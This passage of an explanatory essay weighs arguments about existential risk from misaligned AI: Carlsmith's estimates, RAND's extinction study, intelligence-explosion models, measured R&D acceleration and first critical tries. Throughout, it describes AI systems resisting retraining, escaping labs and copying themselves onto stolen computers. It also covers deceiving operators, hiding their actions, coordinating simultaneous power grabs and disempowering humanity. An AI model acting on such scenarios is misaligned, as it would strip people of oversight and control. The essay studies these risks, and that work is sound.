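Carlsmith argues for a similar danger with much less confidence. In 2021 he set out six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
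| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

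The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith stressed that the numbers were rough, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that misaligned AI systems would go on to disempower nearly everyone. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of that. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents would lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, and that people would have other AI systems to help defend them. He therefore thinks humans would more likely than not keep control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

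But Carlsmith's 40 per cent covers systems that need only outperform the best humans in some important areas, such as science or persuasion, so it does not estimate whether a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his figure for those systems and still expect a superintelligence to succeed. People could also lose control of their future to many competing AI systems, without any single system winning. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, whose future humans collectively decide although no one human rules over them.

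### RAND's study of extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a case that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for such a case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025).

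In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer summarizes the project, which he led. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count disasters that left a viable population.

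For nuclear weapons, the team considered three possibilities: a government gives AI a role in launch decisions, an AI system deceives the people who make them, or it takes control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

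The team could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He believes a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be deadlier. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. An ordinary epidemic might not reach them, but an adversary could go after them. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, an article in The Sociable that quotes the study at length, reports that the team expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI system would therefore have to kill the survivors without help from the people who keep its power and computers running.

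The study's most surprising result was that industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could, in large enough quantities, make the whole planet uninhabitable. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The study calls the gases "a true extinction threat" that might refute its hypothesis. It is uncertain what AI would add, however, so the result may be better evidence about the danger of these gases than about the danger of AI.

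For any of the three routes, an AI system would need to:

- have the goal of causing extinction;
- control key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing;
- keep working without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer says that a system lacking any one of these would fail, but that developers might create one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

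The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. It also argued that predicting the plans of something vastly smarter than oneself is not a reliable way to do research. One reader replied that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe at least one other strategy. The reader is right that "it would think of something" is a weak argument. But a study of three methods can only show that some are possible, not rule out all the others, and RAND's team did not manage to rule out all three.

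The requirement that the AI aim at extinction is also questionable. It makes sense for an attack with existing weapons, which would leave survivors unless someone pursued them. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system that kills people as a side effect of what it does to the planet, for example by using up oxygen or releasing too much heat. Humans have driven many species extinct without meaning to. However, an AI system would need to control a huge amount of industry before it could do the same to humans, so this scenario depends on a takeover having already succeeded.

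### Whether people with weaker AI are the greater danger

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks the focus on superintelligence is a mistake. He argues that an intelligence cut off from the world cannot hurt anyone, so the danger comes from whatever it is connected to. Stalin was not superintelligent, but through the Soviet security services he could have a million people killed in two years, which he could not have done in Switzerland. On this view, a superintelligence would be one more user of dangerous tools that already exist and that specialised software is making available to more people.

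Sotos puts this into a formula. Suppose that N people can each end civilisation, and that each has the same small chance, P, of doing so in any year. The median time that civilisation lasts, L, is

$$L = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, L is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P shortens L by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, L is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. These inputs are illustrative assumptions.

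The result is so small because Sotos counts a superintelligence as no more dangerous than one person. He also considers a murderous one with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he calculates is equivalent to about 50,000 extra people. This does not worry him, because he thinks the world will have 50,000 such people before it has such a machine. But in his example with 3,000 people, adding this machine would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. The formula cannot show that superintelligence is unimportant, since the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about P. It also counts only the end of civilisation, so it leaves out a takeover after which civilisation continues under AI control.

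His advice to secure laboratories, weapons and infrastructure is better than his title, since it would make them harder for people or AI systems to misuse. Vermeer recommends similar measures, including fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that taking control required killing about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, if that were its goal.

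The percentage is misleading because the deaths in Rotterdam do not measure how much force it took to make the Dutch surrender. They surrendered because a large army had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI system would need a comparable threat against every major country, including those with nuclear weapons. But the Observatory is right that taking control is much easier than killing everyone, since the hardest problem RAND identified, reaching isolated communities, would not stop a takeover.

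The same point weakens the argument that AI would spare people because it needs them. A system that relied on human engineers and power workers would have reason to keep them alive, but also to make them obey.

A misaligned superintelligence might not need to use force to reach everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes work by Kulveit and colleagues on how people could gradually lose influence as economies, cultures and governments come to depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over decisions is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically take them back.

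In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines whether powerful AI would disempower people at all. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain substantial power and do not care about human flourishing. He distinguishes *power to* do things from *power over* others. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power to do many things without reducing anyone else's power. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns *power to*, so it does not automatically follow that humans would be disempowered.

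Bales distinguishes three ways it could happen. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. (A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it.) In *incapacitation*, people can no longer get what they need for a good life, such as food, shelter and friendships. In *disenfranchisement*, humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation.

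Whether a misaligned superintelligence would reach everyone depends partly on its goals. A system that only had to advise on one share trade in the next minute would have little reason to control civilisation, but one that tried to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might seek control of everything.

Whether AI systems would take control of people would also depend on how strong the systems were. A weak system could not do so, and a very strong one might have little use for people's labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure whether it exists. Even in that range, trade could suit an AI system better than force, because people might fight back with AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals. A very strong system could still be dangerous, because if it gained nothing from humans, it would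 have one less reason to avoid harming them while it changed the world around them.

Bales concludes that AI power could lead to all three forms of disempowerment (domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement), but that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. To dominate or incapacitate all of humanity, AI systems would have to affect people's lives in every community, whereas disenfranchising everyone would require only control over the decisions that shape civilisation. A farmer on a remote island might lose any say in the future without noticing a difference in daily life.

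### Conquests and coups

Small groups have several times taken control of much larger ones. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expedition, and how Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Normans and their allies beat an army drawn from a much larger kingdom. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took over Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations before their rivals could organise a response.

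The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires show that a small group can defeat a large society by seizing the institutions through which that society acts. But they are poor evidence that superior intelligence is enough to do this, because the conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Cortés had the help of peoples who resented Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the Inca population. A misaligned AI might also find allies among people who expected to benefit, but it could not count on a crisis like the one Pizarro found.

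The essay's cases are also selected to support its thesis. It does not list failed coups or expeditions that never came back, so it cannot show how often a small, well-coordinated group succeeds. Even some of its successful leaders eventually lost. A coalition defeated Napoleon, and senators assassinated Caesar.

The East India Company is a more useful precedent because it began as a trading company. It gradually acquired an army and began to collect taxes and make laws, until it ruled large parts of India. Its history counts against the hope that an AI system with good reasons to trade would leave people in charge.

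None of these takeovers was global. Portugal used better ships and cannon to control sea routes from fortified coastal posts, but it did not rule most of the people inland. The Bolsheviks needed years of civil war to secure the rest of Russia. When a conquest is limited, outsiders can also reverse it. The Dutch regained their freedom in 1945 because Allied armies defeated Germany. If AI systems controlled every country, there would be no outside army to free anyone.

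## How fast humans could lose control

A nuclear missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so people already face a danger that moves too fast for them to respond.

Whether people can stop a disaster depends on how quickly harm builds up compared with how quickly they can notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. An asteroid travels faster than any missile, yet astronomers may have decades to deflect it. In a nuclear war, little could stop the explosions once the missiles were in flight, but the famine that followed would develop over months, which would give survivors some time to ration food and change crops. Governments have also prepared in ways that give them more time to decide. Missile submarines hide at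 sea and would survive a surprise attack, so a president who receives a warning of incoming missiles can wait to find out whether it is real.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the technology of the past century arriving in ten years, with political events speeding up to match. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks." Human thought and parliamentary timetables would not speed up even if technology did, so for decision-makers it would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

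### How AI could speed up its own development

The main reason to expect humans to lose control quickly is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that can outdo people at every intellectual task can also outdo them at designing machines. AI systems help researchers build a better system, which then helps them more with the next one.

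Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take longer because they depend on factories. The paper came out in September, and its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. That month Pachocki also called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

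Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

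Millions of extra researchers would not necessarily make progress accelerate, because each discovery may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that the capability of the best AI system, on some numerical scale, takes 12 months to double for the first time. The effect of the feedback loop depends on how long each later doubling takes compared with the one before:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
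|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 3 months | 33 months | 39 months |
| The same | 12 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 times as long | 25 months | 89 months | 312 months |

In the first row, better AI systems speed up research by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. In the last row, the difficulty has the larger effect. The second doubling takes between 8 and 14 months in all three cases, so people living through it might struggle to tell which case they were in. By the tenth doubling, the slowest case is more than 22 years behind the fastest.

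### Whether growth could become infinite

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that any number of them would fit into 40 months. Taken literally, capability would become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what it would take for that to happen. The usual model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where A is capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability affects the speed of improvement. If r is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, the doublings get longer. If r is greater than 1, they get shorter, and A reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the last, so the 0.7 and 1.2 in the table correspond to values of r of about 1.5 and 0.7.

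Ord shows that the singularity depends on the choice of formula. Suppose that A counts the AI systems doing research, and that each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\log A$$

and A eventually outgrows any exponential but never becomes infinite. For a general formula f(A), starting from capability A₀, the time to reach infinity is

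$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

and there is a singularity only if this comes to a finite number.

Ord's second point is more important for AI. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system cannot help with research until someone has built it. He calls the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*. If Tₙ is the generation time of the nth trip and Aₙ is the capability at the end of it, a singularity requires both of these conditions:

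$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_n \to \infty$$

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of a singularity in 1985. In his example, AI systems that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if there is any minimum time each generation must take, there can be no singularity, however much better each generation is.

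Ord thinks a minimum time for each improvement is very likely. Improving the software tools around an AI model can take seconds, but improving its initial training takes months, and replacing today's method of making advanced chips could take decades. Suppose that in the first row of the table every new system takes at least three months to build and can at most double the capability of the last. The first four doublings take 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months. The fifth would take 2.9 months without the minimum, but it takes three, as does every doubling after it. Capability then grows sixteenfold a year until it reaches some other limit.

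Ord considers a similar course plausible: steady growth at the pace of human researchers, acceleration as AI takes over their work, steady growth at a much faster pace, and finally a plateau. This does not reassure him, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress.

### How large the speed-up might be

Chan and colleagues use a version of the same model with two opposing forces:

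$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Averaging estimates from the history of three fields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

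The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. It also conflicts with Ord's point about generation time, because the third doubling would take 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving one model after its initial training, but they do not know how much this would help. The calculation implies that capability would become infinite less than two months after progress passed ten times its present speed. That is impossible, so the calculation must fail at about the point where it gives its most striking result.

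The estimates of λ and β are uncertain too. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range for λ divided by β extends below 1, and a value below 1 would mean that progress slows down. The estimates may be too high because the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which could make them too low.

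Computing power may be the tightest limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. It could if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Nobody has published the data that would settle which is true.

The philosopher William MacAskill expects a smaller speed-up than many who worry about AI. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of AI progress will happen in one year, though he gives a much larger speed-up a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. About four years separated GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, from GPT-4, which could answer difficult questions about science and law. If he is right, and a law responding to a new AI system takes a year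 to pass, AI will have made three to five years' worth of progress by then.

Technology in general could speed up even without a feedback loop in AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers, even if companies stop adding computing power. They estimated in 2025 that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing less than 5 per cent a year. They expect the largest speed-up in mathematics and computer science and the smallest in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

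This unevenness matters for safety because defences may lag behind attacks. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence are both mostly digital and could accelerate together.

### What AI companies have measured

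AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a member of the company's research staff. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The results varied by type of task, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

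These figures show that AI is taking over research work quickly, but not how much faster the research is going. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so 46 per cent of those tasks is not 46 per cent of all research. Even if agents did 46 per cent of all research instantly, and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements, because the supply of computing power and the work that is hardest to automate will hold it back. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output.

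METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much AI development at Anthropic had accelerated. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

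The estimate of twice the pace could be far off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors.

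Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). MacAskill's figure of three to five times after full automation looks cautious if AI that does only part of the work has already doubled the pace.

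Other data suggest a slower pace. A METR note from August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, tracked records in seven computing-efficiency problems, including training a small language model and compressing text, and found no clear acceleration. AI had contributed to some of the records in two of the problems.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that by September the best systems could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from real work at OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. He argues that real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour neat tasks with a clear right answer.

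Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a benchmark trend. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because an agent that often fails can still save time if a researcher can check its work quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also reports that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. On the evidence so far, AI is speeding up AI research, probably less than threefold, and nobody has yet shown that the speed-up is self-reinforcing.

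### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI systems would keep getting better at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than any human. Very few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, so he thinks anyone who predicts it for intelligence needs unusually strong evidence. He argues that Good, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have not supplied that evidence.

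He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single step that cannot speed up, such as a slow experiment, limits the whole process. Chips and power stations face physical limits. Past growth in computing power has also improved performance surprisingly little. Over several decades, computing power grew exponentially, while chess programs and weather forecasts improved at a roughly steady rate.

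Steady progress in computer chess is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. Ord points out that the Elo scale, the usual rating for chess players, is logarithmic. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the steady rise counts against an explosion only if one assumes that intelligence should be measured on a scale like Elo.

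The point about ideas getting harder to find is stronger, but the models above already include it as β. The supply of researchers, however, has changed. Faster chips did not directly create more chip designers, whereas a more efficient AI system lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. Chan and colleagues try to estimate whether this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and their ranges are wide enough that Thorstad could well be right.

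Thorstad wrote before METR had measured any acceleration at an AI company, but one doubling of the pace is still far from the sustained growth he doubts. His arguments are strongest against an explosion that continues through many doublings. They are weaker against three to five years of progress in a single year, which may be too fast for governments to keep up with.

### How slowly technology spreads

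A second group of sceptics accepts that AI may improve quickly but expects its effects to take decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

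Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators, insurers and managers demand evidence that it works. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years of testing on real roads, which no amount of computing could replace. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that a more intelligent system must end up with more power, because people decide how much authority to give it and can keep that authority limited. If they are right, societies will be able to correct mistakes as they appear, as they did with earlier technologies.

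Chatbots have been adopted rapidly, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people use them only lightly, and that occasional use changes an economy much less than reorganising it would. That is fair, but AI companies adopt their own systems far faster than hospitals or factories do, as OpenAI's figures show. A superintelligence could therefore emerge inside a company while the rest of the economy still looked much as it does today.

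A misaligned system might also take access that nobody had granted, for example by stealing passwords. But slow adoption would still hinder it, because with fewer automated machines to take over, it would need more human helpers, any of whom might report it. So even if an intelligence explosion took a year, a takeover could take much longer.

### Losing control slowly

Humans could also lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can force concessions by withholding their labour or support. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, people would lose this leverage even if they kept the vote. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their governments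 depend less on taxpayers and are often less responsive to them.

In this scenario, humans could lose control without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that kept human managers as a precaution might lose business to a rival that did not, and a country that kept human generals might fear an enemy whose forces reacted faster. Each loss of human influence would also make the next more likely. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits persuading voters and legislators to remove the remaining limits on AI.

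The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm is survivable alone, but together they weaken institutions until society collapses from a shock it could have withstood when healthy. The collapse may be quick even though the damage leading to it took years.

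Both works describe how humans could slowly lose control, and neither measures how likely this is. Slow change gives people time to organise, so Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people would not use their power while they still had it. Competition is their best explanation, but governments have limited competition before, for instance by banning child labour. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require misalignment, because humanity as a whole could lose its influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. The scenario shows that humans could lose control slowly, but it is only partly about misaligned superintelligence.

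### What remains of the difference if change is slow

People respond quickly enough to some slow harms but not to others. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, which industry could replace fairly cheaply. Carbon dioxide has also built up slowly, but replacing the world's energy system has been slower still. The claim that AI would outpace any human response could be true whether humans lose control quickly or slowly, but in the slow case it becomes a claim about politics and is much harder to establish.

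The harm could reach just as far if change is slow, because trade and military rivalry could spread dependence on AI to every country. People who refused to depend on it would, however, have longer to build alternatives. A misaligned system would find it harder to surprise its opponents, because they would have other AI systems nearly as capable, but it would have years to earn their trust.

If AI progress is slow, the harm from misaligned AI is less certain to be permanent. People might get more than one attempt at making powerful AI safe, and they could reverse many early mistakes. The harm would become permanent only if they lost the means to correct it before they recognised the need to. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is impossible to miss, this loss could happen gradually, with no single day on which people stopped being able to overrule the systems they rely on.

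Nuclear weapons have left people largely able to correct their mistakes, at least while nobody uses them. Governments have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which was possible partly because nobody needed the warheads to keep hospitals open or collect taxes. A government that relied on AI systems to run its hospitals, tax collection and army might keep the legal right to switch them off but be unable to function without them.

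## Whether there would be a second chance

As long as people can switch off an AI system that misbehaves, they can find out what went wrong and build a better one. They lose that safeguard once AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people are safe only if the systems do not try to kill or disempower them. The first critical try is the first time people have to rely on this.

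In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith warns that the phrase can make any danger sound worse than it is. Someone who drinks poisoned water may not live to learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water without fear because it is so rarely poisoned. Existential risks by definition rule out learning from the failure itself, since nobody would be left with the power to put things right. How worried we should be therefore depends on how likely the failure is.

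People sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt in 1969. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the fear about AI is that no safe rehearsal would be close enough to the real thing.

The first critical try might also be hard to recognise, because the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed may rise gradually from one AI system to the next, with no clear point at which the danger begins.

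### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

An AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other. For example, a system might escape from its developer, copy itself onto thousands of stolen computers and overpower everyone who tried to stop it. (Carlsmith counts copies as one agent if they share a goal and an origin.) People could prevent this by spreading power widely and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world stays strong compared with any single system. That would be difficult if an intelligence explosion put one system far ahead.

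The obvious way to contain a powerful AI agent is to use other AI agents. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent defender, and an army run by AI might be the only match for another. No single agent could then take over, but all of them together could, which Carlsmith calls a *coordination* advantage. Soldiers are in a similar position, because they could overthrow their government together but not alone. Most armies don't, partly because most soldiers don't want to and partly because it is hard to plot in secret.

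People could try to deny AI agents the private channels they would need to plot together, and could rely more on security tools that are not agents and on technology whose workings humans can check. Carlsmith expects such measures to help with systems that are only somewhat better than humans, but doubts that people could prevent highly superintelligent agents from coordinating.

AI agents might try to seize power at the same time without needing to communicate. Suppose a war or a massive cyberattack leaves governments barely functioning, and several agents independently conclude that this is their best chance. Or one agent tries first and others join in, hoping to share the gains. If people could survive any one of these attempts but not all of them within a few days, the agents have a *short-term correlation* advantage. Cutting off their communications would not remove it, so Carlsmith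 considers it harder to avoid than a coordination advantage. To avoid it, countries would have to be able to withstand a crisis without giving every AI system a reason to act at the same time.

With a *long-term correlation* advantage, attempts to seize power could be months apart. An agent might escape from a laboratory in one country and start acquiring money and computers, and six months later an unrelated agent might do the same elsewhere. People would have time to recover from the first escape before the next, so this kind of takeover is easier to avoid. They would lose control only if they repeatedly failed to notice or contain the problem. People could also lose control through gradual disempowerment, without any agent deliberately seizing power.

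### Surviving more than one critical try

Getting the first critical try right would not end the danger, because companies might go on to build more powerful systems. If the nth critical try has a probability pₙ of ending in catastrophe, given that all the earlier ones went well, the probability of surviving N of them is

$$S_N = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N)$$

With a 10 per cent risk each time, humanity would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten tries. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each time, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving however many tries it made. Humanity would have a lasting chance of survival only if the risks from all the tries added up to a finite number. A risk that fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the try, would not fall fast enough.

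The risk could fall over time, because each success would be evidence that the methods worked, and the resulting AI systems could help with the next generation. But the next generation would also be more capable, so a method that had worked several times could still fail.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that most of the danger from AI comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The first system strong enough to do so will have options that no earlier system had. Its good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, and if it does not, nobody will be able to correct the error. Yudkowsky thought that scientists would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

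He compared it to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars and getting it back proves little, even if their character never changes, because a thief has good reason to return ten dollars and wait for the billion.

Critics often took him to mean that experiments on weaker AI systems were useless. In a 2026 essay he denied this and suggested "irretrievability" as a name that would be harder to misunderstand. His examples were projects in which capable people had prepared carefully and still failed.

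An AI system that resisted retraining would have a fault that prevented its developers from correcting it, as happened with NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander. The engineers had made the lander's software replaceable so that they could fix errors. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not send a correction.

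NASA's Mars Observer spacecraft disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked into its pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the equipment on Earth, but could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness there. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that keeping a superintelligence under control would be harder than the most difficult space missions.

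Yudkowsky's military example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929. France applied what it had learned from the First World War, but that was not enough to win the next war. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to send reinforcements. In May 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond effectively, and France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

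At Chernobyl in 1986, a nuclear reactor exploded during a safety test, although similar reactors had run for years and Soviet engineers had a detailed theory of why they were safe. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods briefly increased the reaction before they could stop it. Engineers had already seen this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. Chernobyl therefore illustrates how a safety mechanism can make things worse, but it is a poor example of a danger that nobody could have discovered in advance.

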